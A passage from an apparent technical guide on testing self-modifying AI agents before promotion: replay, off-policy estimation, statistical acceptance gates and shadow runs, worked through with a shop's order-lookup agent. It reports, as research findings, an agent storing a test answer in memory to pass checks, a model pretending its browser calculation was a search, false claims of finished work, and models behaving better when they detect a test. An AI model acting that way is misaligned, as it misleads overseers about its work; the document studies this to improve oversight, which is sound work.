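Replay suits this task unusually well because the agent reads stored measurements and names a cause without changing anything. The stored data covers any query a candidate makes, and engineers have already established the right answer. A support agent that issues refunds has neither advantage, so the shop shouldn't expect a gap of this size.

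When a proposal fails, the design gives the agent the failing cases and lets it revise and resubmit the proposal, up to three rounds in all. This weakens the second gate if the cases come from that gate, because the agent has seen part of the test before revising the proposal. Lonkar's rule would then require new cases, and repeated attempts also use up the error budget.

### Estimating a new strategy from old decisions

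When a change alters only a choice the agent makes, such as when to hand a conversation to a person, the shop may be able to estimate the result without simulating anything. This method, called off-policy evaluation, uses records made under one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how another would have done.

Replay is difficult because each record shows the result of only one choice. If the agent asked a customer to retype the order number, nobody knows what would have happened if it had called a colleague. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) addresses this problem for a Yahoo system that chose which news story to show each visitor. Li and colleagues avoided simulating readers, since a simulator would have built its designers' assumptions into the test. Instead, they used logs from a period when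 the system picked stories at random, with equal chances. For each logged visit, they checked which story the new policy would have shown. They kept the visit if that was the story the visitor actually saw and discarded it otherwise. The average result over the kept visits is an unbiased estimate of how the new policy would perform. These estimates agreed well with live tests on Yahoo's front page.

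Few businesses choose at random with equal chances. If the system made some choices more often than others but recorded the probability each time, the inverse-propensity formula corrects for the difference:

V = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ · mᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of recorded decisions, rᵢ is the result of decision i, and mᵢ is 1 if the new policy would have made the same choice and 0 if not. pᵢ is the probability with which the old policy made the recorded choice. If the old policy made a choice one time in five, that choice appears in the log a fifth as often as it would have under a policy that always made it, so each appearance counts five times.

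In an invented example, the shop has 100 conversations in which the lookup failed. The incumbent either asked the customer to retype the number or handed the conversation to a person, choosing partly at random. The candidate would always hand the conversation to a person.

| Type of conversation | Number | Incumbent's chance of handing over | Handed over | Of those, resolved | Resolved ÷ chance |
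|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple typing error | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 9 | 45 |
| Complicated order | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 25 |

Of the 50 conversations that the incumbent handed over, 29 ended well, or 58%. If it also resolved 32 of the 50 in which it asked for the number again, its overall rate is 61%. The incumbent mostly handed over the hard cases, which makes handing over look like the worse strategy. The formula gives the candidate a rate of (45 + 25) / 100, or 70%, so the candidate is probably better.

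The estimate depends heavily on a few conversations, though. Each simple conversation that the incumbent handed over counts five times, so one different outcome among those ten would move the result by five percentage points. If the incumbent had never handed over a simple case, the log would contain no outcomes for that choice and no formula could supply them, which is the same problem that arises when a candidate leaves the record.

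The problem is much worse for long sequences of decisions. If a candidate agrees with the incumbent on half of its choices, it will agree on ten in a row in about one session in a thousand. The method therefore suits a single decision with a few options, such as when to retry, but is of little use for an agent's whole session.

Replay also distorts the test of a policy that learns as it runs. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that a news story stays in circulation for between a few hours and two days and steadily loses appeal. Because replay discards most visits, the news changes many times faster for the new policy than it would in service, leaving far less time to learn about each story. The paper suggests that this distortion explains how an algorithm that ignored information about readers won a competition that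 the organisers scored by replay.

### A case where the record can answer everything

Off-policy evaluation is unnecessary when a program can calculate the result of any choice. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, depends on such a calculation. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, the models propose edits, and only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool from which the next edits start.

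*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) includes data-centre scheduling, which means deciding which machine should run each job, in its list of uses. AlphaEvolve produced a short scoring rule for that decision, and Google tested the rule in a simulator on historical workloads before deploying it. Google reported in 2025 that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results.

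The company reported the figures itself, but the agreement is plausible. A job needs about the same memory and processing time whichever machine runs it, so a simulator can calculate how a different placement would have turned out. Customer conversations are harder to replay because a customer's next message depends on what the agent has just said.

### Re-running real conversations with a new model

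Collections of failures and protected cases cover only what somebody thought worth saving. Williams and colleagues instead use a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or false statements about tool use. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the rate after release, and they later run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

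The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It tested whole new models rather than edits that an agent proposed, but the procedure would be the same for either.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replay's forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7.

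Assuming that nothing would change takes far less work than replay, and it was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecast was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and the results did not support the preregistered hypothesis that replay would be more accurate overall. Replay did better in the categories that changed substantially, which matter most to a gate, and was closer in 8 of those 11.

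The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its behavior in real use. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference had to come from the test environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

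The shop can copy this check with little effort by replaying lookup-14 on lookup-14's own recordings before it tests lookup-15. If the results differ from what happened in service by more than chance would explain, the stubs need repair before the shop can use them to evaluate the patch.

Tests built from recorded conversations are also harder for a model to recognise, which matters if the model behaves better when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

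The size of the sample limits what replay can find. OpenAI says the rarest problems its experiments could detect occur about once in 200,000 messages. With 1,000 random conversations, the shop would have a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects 3 in every 1,000 customers, and a greater chance of missing anything rarer. If customers with several open orders are that rare among those who mistype a number, a random sample could easily miss the fault in the e-mail fallback. For that reason, the shop still needs to choose some protected cases by hand.

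Recordings become less useful as the work changes. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were still informative for ordinary chat, but in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims about finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. Old chats contain few tool calls, so they give a model few chances to misreport one. The shop would face the same problem if it let its agent issue refunds, because none of its existing recordings would show how customers ask for them.

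## How much evidence is enough to accept a change

After replay, the shop has results for lookup-14 and lookup-15 on the same cases. It still needs a rule for deciding from those results whether to accept the change, and the rule it chooses affects how often it makes a false acceptance.

### The greedy gate

The simplest rule accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current version. Researchers call this the greedy gate. According to *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), nearly all self-modifying agents use it when they run unattended. The greedy gate makes two kinds of error.

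A gate that accepts any patch scoring higher than the current version can accept a useless patch by chance. Suppose a patch makes no real difference, but the two versions disagree on 44 cases because language models are somewhat random. Each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the patch comes out ahead about 44% of the time. If an agent proposes ten such patches, four or five will be accepted on average.

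ZayxShawn measured the effect on small language models that rewrote their own prompts for arithmetic and science questions. In one set of runs, no large improvement was available, but the greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Of these, 72% to 100% did not improve results on separate questions. The most fragile agent ended 4.9 percentage points worse than it started.

A single unlucky acceptance can do more damage than that. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes an agent that wrote programs to solve problems. The agent proposed a new instruction to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem. On 40 test problems, four scores rose and two fell. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the change. On 300 other problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One problem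 was to work out the number of days off in a year on Mars, and its first example was a year of exactly two weeks. The changed agent's program handled whole weeks correctly but got the leftover days wrong.

The other kind of error comes from reusing test cases. Gao and colleagues also ran an agent for ten rounds, using the same 20 questions to generate its proposals and to test them. Its score on those questions rose by 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, its score rose by 5.1 points after the first round and then declined, finishing about 2 points below where it began. One accepted change had stored a test question and its correct answer in the agent's memory.

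### The patch on 400 new cases

Suppose the shop collects 400 cases that were not used to write the patch and runs both versions on each. Both versions get the same result on 356. Lookup-15 alone solves 30, and lookup-14 alone solves 14, so the patch gains 16 cases, or 4 percentage points.

The exact binomial test looks only at the 44 cases on which the versions differ. If the patch is no better than the incumbent, it has at most an even chance of winning each of them. The chance of 30 or more wins is then at most

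p = [C(44,30) + C(44,31) + … + C(44,44)] / 2⁴⁴ ≈ 0.011,

where C(44,30) is the number of ways to choose 30 cases out of 44. This p-value is the chance that a useless patch would do at least this well. The shop accepts the patch if p is no higher than a level it chose beforehand, and that level is also the highest chance of acceptance it allows a useless patch.

At the customary level of 0.05, the patch passes. But the agent will propose more patches, and with 14 useless ones tested at that level, the chance that at least one gets through can be better than even. The shop can instead set a total error budget of 0.05 and give the kth attempt a level of

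0.05 / [k(k+1)].

That gives 0.025 for the first attempt, 0.0083 for the second and 0.0042 for the third. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the levels never add up to more than 0.05, however many attempts there are. The same evidence is therefore enough to accept the patch on the agent's first attempt but not on its second.

The binomial test also requires the shop to fix the number of cases in advance. If the shop checked the p-value after every 50 cases and stopped at the first good result, it would accept too many useless patches. A betting test removes this restriction. The shop starts with an imaginary 1 euro and stakes a fixed fraction of its money on the candidate each time the versions differ. With a fraction of 0.3, each win multiplies the money by 1.3 and each loss by 0.7. If the patch is no better, these bets are at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of *ever*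 reaching 20 euros is at most one in 20. The shop can therefore check its total after every case and accept the patch at level 0.05 as soon as it has 20 euros.

For this patch, the money ends at 1.3³⁰ × 0.7¹⁴, or about 17.8 euros. The patch fails unless the total passed 20 euros earlier in the run. Even betting the best fixed fraction in hindsight, about 0.36, would end at 19.6 euros. A test that can be stopped at any time requires stronger evidence, and here that requirement changes the decision.

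| Rule | Required for acceptance | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy gate | More wins than losses | 30 to 14 | Accept |
| Binomial test, first attempt | p of at most 0.025 | 0.011 | Accept |
| Binomial test, second attempt | p of at most 0.0083 | 0.011 | Reject |
| Betting test, level 0.05 | 20 euros at any point | 17.8 at the end | Reject, unless it reached 20 earlier |
| No-regression rule | No case gets worse | 14 losses | Reject |

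The no-regression rule, which resembles the one in the Self-Healing Harness, would reject the patch even if some of the 14 losses were due to chance. The other rules let gains offset losses, which makes sense only if a gain and a loss matter about equally.

### A limit for each candidate

PACE is a betting test used as a promotion gate. ZayxShawn sets the betting fraction at 0.5 and the significance level at 0.05, so eight wins without a loss are enough to accept a candidate. A clearly better candidate therefore needs few test cases.

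To test whether PACE could distinguish a real improvement from noise, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction in an agent's prompt and had a second model propose edits. Over five runs with each of two models, the greedy gate accepted an average of 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those acceptances were false. PACE accepted only the edit that removed the harmful instruction, and used about 18% fewer test cases. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases did equally well, so most of the benefit in this comparison came from requiring statistical evidence at all. When the planted instruction was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy gate gained 18, but 17% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were harmful.

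PACE limits the chance of false acceptance for each candidate separately, so if an agent proposes 100 useless changes, the shop could still expect up to five to pass. PACE also reuses the same 40 cases in every round. ZayxShawn's proof covers a single candidate and its own stream of results, and he leaves the effect of reuse over a whole run to be tested by experiment.

### One error budget for the whole history

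In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the chance of error across the entire series of changes. They replace the formal proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed with a statistical certificate, a test result showing, with a known limit on the chance of error, that the candidate beats the incumbent on a stated measure.

The agent may develop and screen a candidate in any way. The system then freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the method of drawing cases. It numbers the attempt and sets aside that attempt's share of the error budget before collecting new paired evidence. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its share, and a restart must not reset the attempt count.

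The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let Hₖ mean that the kth candidate is no better than the incumbent, and let Aₖ mean that the gate accepts it. A valid certificate ensures that, when Hₖ is true, the chance of Aₖ is at most αₖ, given everything that happened before the test. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So

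P(any false acceptance) ≤ P(H₁ and A₁) + P(H₂ and A₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ,

where δ is the total error budget. The attempts don't need to be independent of one another, so the agent can learn from earlier results when it writes its next proposal. What matters is that each test is valid for the candidate it examines. If so, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is an improvement and the system never gets worse on the chosen measure.

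Wu and colleagues tried this on a problem where they could calculate the true value of every change. The system had to choose how finely to divide a range when approximating an integral, and could move between seven settings. They simulated 2,000 histories of 40 rounds each. Screening alone, which adopted a change if it did better on eight sampled tasks, adopted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the histories. The full gate adopted no such changes. The final success rate was 77.7% with the gate and 75.8% with screening alone, but the gate used about nine times as many paired tests.

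This is good evidence for confirming promising results on more cases, but much weaker evidence for setting a total error budget, because testing every candidate at level 0.05 also produced no false acceptances and used fewer resources. When Wu and colleagues required a more accurate integral, even screening alone produced no errors, and all the policies that could accept changes finished with the same success rate.

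A second set of simulations used artificial candidates, some good, some useless and some harmful. Here the total budget did reduce false acceptances. At least one occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of histories, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when each test used level 0.05. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. With the budget, the system also rejected more good changes and finished with a lower score in all four settings.

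### What a strict budget costs

The levels shrink with each attempt, so good changes become harder to accept. Wu and colleagues calculated that for a true gain of 0.10 on their artificial scale, the test had a 29% chance of accepting the change at level 0.05. At the level for the tenth attempt, the chance was below 5%. The shop should therefore screen patches on old cases first and save its numbered attempts for those that look promising.

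It should also work out beforehand how many cases it needs. Wu and colleagues give a condition for a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. If μ is the true gain, α the level and β the acceptable chance of missing the gain, the test has enough cases when

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4 points at level 0.05, the inequality requires about 11,250 pairs. That number is sufficient but not necessary, because the inequality has to hold for any pattern of results, including those where the two versions differ widely, and the shop's versions tie on 89% of cases. If the true rates of wins and losses matched those in the example, the binomial test would need only about 500 pairs, so the choice of test can matter as much as the size of the budget.

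Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on a real image classifier, with 25,000 paired draws for each of two attempts. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development, but in confirmation it did better than the incumbent on 401 cases and worse on 405, so the system kept the incumbent. These attempts show that the procedure works mechanically, but two are too few to measure how often it would make mistakes over a long series.

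### A limit on the share of bad changes

One bad change among 50 good ones may be a price worth paying. The method from Gao and colleagues, called TRUST, therefore limits the *false evolution rate*:

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)].

R is the number of accepted changes, F is the number of those that reduce the true score by at least a tolerance ε, and E is the expected value. The gate is designed to keep this rate at or below a chosen limit q.

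Evidence takes the form of an e-value, a number whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is unacceptable. The money in the betting test is one example. TRUST accepts a candidate when its e-value reaches 1/αₜ, where t is the round and

αₜ = ρₜ × Bₜ × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1), up to a fixed maximum.

Bₜ is the remaining budget, ρₜ is the fraction to use in this round, and Rₜ₋₁ is the number of changes accepted so far. With a budget of 0.30 spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first candidate is tested at a level of 0.01 and needs an e-value of 100. After four acceptances, the level rises to 0.05 and an e-value of 20 is enough. The gate can accept weaker evidence at that point because one bad change is a smaller share of five acceptances than of one.

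Before each test begins, a language model also reads the proposal and the history of earlier ones, then recommends using more or less of the budget on it. It can't raise the total. A poor recommendation may cause the gate to miss a good change, but the limit on the false evolution rate still holds. Gao and colleagues removed this step in only one setting, where the final score was 43.8% without it and 44.9% with it. Over five runs, that difference could easily be chance.

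The main experiment covered two models and three benchmarks, in reading comprehension and programming. Each setting had five runs of 30 rounds, with candidates tested on up to 40 cases from a pool of 200. Gao and colleagues then checked every accepted change on 300 separate cases and counted it as inferior if it brought no improvement. On average, 45.59% of the changes that the greedy gate accepted were inferior, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest drop in score during a run averaged 5.0 points with the greedy gate and less than 0.1 with TRUST.

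The final results were much closer. Averaged over the six settings, agents gained 24.8 points with TRUST, 23.6 with the greedy gate and 22.4 with PACE. The greedy gate beat TRUST in two settings. PACE had a lower share of inferior acceptances than TRUST, at 1.1%, so TRUST's advantage over PACE came from accepting more good changes. All the agents began with planted weaknesses, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title shown, and any gate that let the agent remove them would produce a large gain.

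Two versions of Statistical Gödel Machines did badly in the same comparison. One accepted nothing, and the other accepted three changes across all its runs, largely because the samples were small. With Gao and colleagues' settings, a candidate in the first round had to lead by about 32 points on 40 cases to pass the Hoeffding version. They didn't include the betting version, which would have been a fairer comparison with TRUST.

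The guarantee is much looser than the results. Gao and colleagues set q at 0.30 and ε at 0.10, so the proof allows an average of 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by 10 points or more. They observed a rate of 2.78% in these experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee a rate that low elsewhere.

### Whether the correction for reused cases is enough

The proof also depends on an assumption about reuse. TRUST returns each round's cases to the pool, so after ten rounds of 40 cases, the agent will have received feedback on roughly 89% of the pool's 200 cases. Candidates may then look better on those cases than they are. To compensate, the gate raises the standard of evidence in proportion to the chance that the next case is reused.

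The strength of this correction, β, was 0.01 on a scale that halves score differences, so it allows for previously used cases to overstate a candidate's score by 2 points. For example, the proof assumes that a candidate whose true score is 10 points lower will score at least 8 points lower, on average, on cases the gate has used before.

Gao and colleagues don't test this assumption, and they say their study gives no way to find the right value of β from data. In their experiment with 20 reused questions, the gain on those questions ended up nearly 27 points higher than the gain on new ones, or about 2.7 points a round, which gives reason to doubt the assumption. However, that experiment used the greedy gate and very few questions, so it was a harsher setting than TRUST normally faces.

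A simple calculation also suggests that the assumption is least safe in the early rounds, when the agent has only a few cases to memorise. In the main experiment, a proposal could add up to three past cases to the agent's memory. After the first round, the gate has used only 40 cases. If the agent had failed three of them and the stored notes now revealed the answers, its score on reused cases would rise by 7.5 points without any improvement elsewhere. The damage is limited because only about one case in five is reused at that stage. Once the gate has used all 200 cases, the same notes would add at most 1.5 points, which is within the allowance.

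A stronger correction can also reduce the final gain. On one benchmark, the share of inferior acceptances fell from 23% with no correction to 10% with β at 0.01 and zero with β at 0.03. The final gain rose from 11.0 points to 11.6, then fell to 7.1. With only five runs for each value, the uncertainty is large.

The shop can mostly avoid the problem by confirming patches on new conversations, which arrive every day. It can pay somebody to establish the right answers for a few hundred of them. If it uses each set for only one confirmation and hides the results from the agent until the decision is final, it doesn't have to guess how much better a patch looks on the old cases than it really is.

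### Changes that affect their own evidence

Fresh cases may still be a poor guide if the change alters what customers do. Once the shop's agent accepts untidy order numbers, more customers may type them that way. The shop's test conversations would then no longer resemble the ones the new version receives.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adds a correction for this to the gate from Wu and colleagues. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same tasks, and the gate calculates a cautious lower estimate, L, of the candidate's gain. It accepts the change if

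L − s × W ≥ −tolerance.

W measures how far apart the two versions' sets of scores are, and s estimates how strongly a change in the agent affects its future inputs. The levels again come from a fixed error budget that shrinks with every attempt. If the evidence isn't good enough, the gate returns "no solution found" and keeps the incumbent.

The weak point is s, which the shop would have to know before seeing how customers react. Each statistical part of the design comes from published work, but Sengupta acknowledges that he doesn't prove the combination is safe when the agent writes its own proposals. He also left this gate out of the live software-repair experiments because it took too long to run, so the gains reported there don't measure how well the gate works.

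*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, which Wu and colleagues call Safe Harness, deals with the more familiar problem of fixing some tasks while damaging others. Its rule has two parts. The gain from tasks on which the current agent fails must be at least τ, measured as a contribution to the overall score. The average change on tasks where it succeeds must be no more than δ, which here is a limit on change and not an error budget. If Z is the current failure rate, the rule also requires

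τ > (1 − Z) × δ,

plus an allowance for errors in estimating each quantity.

Suppose lookup-14 solved 300 of the shop's 400 cases and failed 100. The patch fixes 30 of the failures, which adds 7.5 points to the overall score, and breaks 14 of the 300 successes, or 4.7%. With δ set at 5%, the gain has to exceed 0.75 × 5, or 3.75 points, before any allowance for error. That leaves 3.75 points to cover the uncertainty in all the estimates. A Hoeffding bound for just one proportion measured on 400 cases is about 6 points wide, so the patch would probably fail until the shop collected more cases.

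If the allowances for error are sound, the guaranteed gains from accepted changes add up over a whole run with high probability, even when later proposals depend on earlier decisions. But the rule counts the full permitted change as a possible loss, so with δ at 5%, it has almost no room to confirm an improvement in an agent that already succeeds 95% of the time. For agents near this ceiling, the paper proposes a second rule based on evidence of how much each candidate actually loses on those tasks.

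The gates differ in what they limit and in how they treat small losses.

| Gate | What it limits | Can it knowingly allow a small overall loss? |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of false acceptance for each candidate | No |
| Statistical Gödel Machines | The chance of any false acceptance in the whole history | No |
| TRUST | The average share of accepted changes that lose ε or more | Yes, if the loss is smaller than ε |
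| Sengupta's gate | The chance of a bad acceptance over all attempts, without a proof for the full design | Yes, up to its tolerance |
| Safe Harness | The chance that an accepted change gains less than its guaranteed minimum | No, although single tasks may get worse |

### Small losses that add up

A known weakness of gates that tolerate small losses is that the losses can add up. Suppose the shop accepts any patch that is no more than 1 point worse than the incumbent, perhaps because the patch is faster or cheaper. Each accepted patch becomes the incumbent for the next comparison. After ten patches that each lose 1 point, an agent that solved 90% of cases now solves 80%, even though every decision followed the rule.

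In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied medical prediction software that changes after it has been approved, and called the gradual decline that can result *bio-creep*. Wu and colleagues explain that the three examined rules for approving such changes automatically, including limits on the number and proportion of bad approvals. Feng and colleagues also found that a gate gradually loses its ability to approve good changes as it uses up its error budget. Much of the recent work on self-modifying agents revisits questions that biostatisticians had already raised.

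TRUST shows why designers accept the risk. When Gao and colleagues set the tolerance to zero on one benchmark, the gate accepted no changes in 30 rounds. With a tolerance of 10 points, the agent gained 11.6 points and rarely got worse along the way. At 15 points, the final gain was the same, but 58% of accepted changes were inferior and the average largest drop was 5.3 points. With only 40 cases per test, the gate needed some tolerance to accept any change, but raising the tolerance from 10 to 15 points made it unreliable.

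A tolerance of 10 points would still be dangerous in the shop. Five accepted patches could together lose almost 50 points, even though each stayed within the tolerance. The safest response is to require a real improvement, as Wu and colleagues do. If the shop needs a tolerance, it should also compare each candidate with a fixed earlier version, such as the last one a person approved after a full review. This comparison makes small losses hard to overlook once they add up, such as ten losses of 1 point each.

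### What no acceptance test covers

All these guarantees apply only to the score being measured. If the shop counts a case as solved whenever the customer receives an order status, it will also count cases where the e-mail fallback reports the wrong order. Testing more cases would only make the shop more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The score is also an average, so it can hide rare disasters. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses. A patch might help 4 in every 100 customers but show a customer somebody else's address once in 10,000 conversations. The shop's 400 cases would probably contain no example of this. If one did appear, the binomial test would count it as a single loss, the same as a failed lookup.

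A certificate is valid only for the evaluator that produced it. If the shop replaces the model that judges its agent's answers, Wu and colleagues require a separate argument that the new tests are valid. They warn that starting a new error budget without that argument breaks the original lifetime guarantee. At a minimum, the shop should run both lookup-14 and lookup-15 under the new judge and have a person check the cases where the two judges disagree.

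## Shadow runs on live inputs

Customers' questions give the shop fresh test cases every day. In a shadow run, the shop puts each question to both versions but sends the customer only lookup-14's answer. Hospitals call this a silent trial and have produced much of the published evidence.

### Copying the request and blocking the writes

Suppose a customer asks where order "ab 10482" is. The shop's system passes the message to lookup-14 as usual and puts a copy, with the conversation so far, in a queue for the candidate, lookup-15. Lookup-14 replies without waiting for lookup-15, so the customer gets a reply on time even if the candidate is slow or crashes. The system logs lookup-15's answer, tool calls and response time beside lookup-14's, but doesn't send the candidate's answer to the customer.

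The candidate may read the live order database but must not change anything. When it tries to issue a refund or send an e-mail, a layer between it and its tools records the attempt and returns a fake success message, as a stub does in replay. The candidate should also have a read-only database key, in case the layer fails to recognise a write.

Some reads need blocking too. If the candidate checks an address with an outside mapping service, it sends that address outside the shop. Williams and colleagues argue against letting an unreleased model act directly on live systems because even a test meant to forecast leaks can cause one.

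Timing can create false differences. If lookup-14 cancels an order before lookup-15 reads it, the candidate answers differently for a reason unrelated to the patch. The shop can give both versions the same snapshot of the order, or discard cases where the order changed between the two reads.

The replay recording had no response to a search for "AB10482", but the live database returns one. Live questions also cover things nobody has saved as a test case, such as a new product or a mistake customers started making last week. The agent can't have seen these questions when it wrote the patch.

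Running both versions at once also prevents changes over time from skewing the comparison. In OpenAI's deployments of GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. If the shop compared lookup-15's error rate this week with lookup-14's last month, it couldn't separate the effect of the patch from that of the season.

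### Running the incumbent against itself

Two versions of an agent will sometimes behave differently even if the patch does nothing, because live runs vary. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) therefore calls for separating true regressions from normal variation between runs. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a simple way to do this for ordinary web services. The tool sends every request to the candidate, the incumbent and a second copy of the incumbent. Any difference between the two incumbents' responses is noise, caused by things like timestamps and random numbers.

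Checking requests one at a time can produce false alarms. Twitter gives the example of a response that contains a random true-or-false value. The two incumbents agree on it half the time, and in half of those cases the candidate differs from them, so a quarter of all requests wrongly seem to show a fault in the candidate. Diffy therefore compares how often the incumbents disagree with each other over all requests with how often the candidate disagrees with an incumbent. If the two rates are about the same, it ignores the candidate's differences.

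Suppose the shop does this for 5,000 requests. It counts a disagreement when two runs report a different order or status, or attempt a different action, but ignores wording because a language model may phrase the same answer in many ways. Two runs of the incumbent differ on 300 requests (6%), while the incumbent and the candidate differ on 450 (9%). Noise would account for about 300 of the 450, leaving about 150 differences to explain. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 100 and 200.

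The totals don't show which of the 450 are noise, but the log can narrow the search because it records how lookup-15 found each order. With invented numbers, the differences might divide like this:

| How lookup-15 handled the request | Incumbent disagrees with itself | Candidate disagrees with incumbent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, as before | 262 | 265 | 3 |
| Match after ignoring formatting | 30 | 122 | 92 |
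| Most recent order under the e-mail address | 8 | 63 | 55 |
| Total | 300 | 450 | 150 |

The 92 extra differences in the formatting row are probably mostly fixes. The e-mail fallback produced another 55 extra differences, and a person can read all 63 conversations in that row. If a customer asked about an old order and lookup-15 reported the newest one, the mistake will be among those 63. The shop can run each version ten more times on a single doubtful request before the order's status changes.

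Diffy's comparison can miss a regression when the incumbent's answers vary between runs. Suppose lookup-14 answers a certain type of question correctly half the time and gives the same wrong answer the other half, while lookup-15 always gives that wrong answer. Two runs of lookup-14 differ on half of these questions, and so do a run of lookup-14 and a run of lookup-15, so the comparison shows no difference.

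Running a second copy of the candidate solves this. Let *a* be the rate at which the incumbent disagrees with itself, *b* the rate at which the candidate disagrees with itself, and *c* the rate at which they disagree with each other. If the incumbent gives answer j to a question with probability pⱼ and the candidate gives it with probability qⱼ, then

2c − a − b = 2(1 − Σpⱼqⱼ) − (1 − Σpⱼ²) − (1 − Σqⱼ²) = Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ)².

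The result is zero only if the two versions give each answer at the same rate. In the example, a and c are 0.5 and b is zero, so the result is 0.5 and the change becomes visible.

The shop has to measure the noise again after each promotion, because the promoted version becomes the new incumbent. The system in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* likewise refreshes its baselines whenever the live harness changes.

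### Deciding which answer was right

When the two versions disagree on a live input, it may be too early to tell which one is right. Sometimes waiting for the outcome is enough to find out. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at London's Great Ormond Street children's hospital predicted how long patients would stay, covering 1,052 admissions over six months. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, so the predictions couldn't influence the actual length of stay, which later served as the right answer.

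The shop gets a similar answer when lookup-14 fails and a human colleague finds the order. But it gets no answer when a customer gives up, so somebody also needs to check a random sample of conversations. The shop can apply the statistical tests from the previous stage to these fresh cases.

If a program judges the shadow run, that program also needs a trial. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for signs of fabrication in a live agent's output. On its first day in shadow mode, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field as suspicious repetition. About ten content sources shared that field, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, then ran the checker for 26 days without an alarm.

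Those 26 days are good evidence that the fix worked, but they are compatible with a false alarm about once every nine days. They also don't show that the checker can catch a real fabrication, because it didn't flag any. The evidence for that comes from a separate offline test, in which the checker caught all six planted faults.

### Silent trials in hospitals

In the clearest case of a shadow run preventing harm, *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model in Toronto that reads ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery for an obstruction. On images held back from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

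The team then ran the model on new patients for five months while a separate group kept the model's predictions from the clinicians. On 523 scans from 150 patients, the AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, the share of obstructions on the right side had changed, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

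The earlier test couldn't have found this fault, because its images came from the same source as the training data. A replay has the same weakness if the recordings predate a change in the live system.

Kwong and colleagues had found the fix by experimenting on the first trial's patients, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial. The retrained model achieved an AUROC of 0.91 on 711 scans from 202 patients. If a shadow run leads to a change in lookup-15, the shop should likewise test the changed version in a new shadow run.

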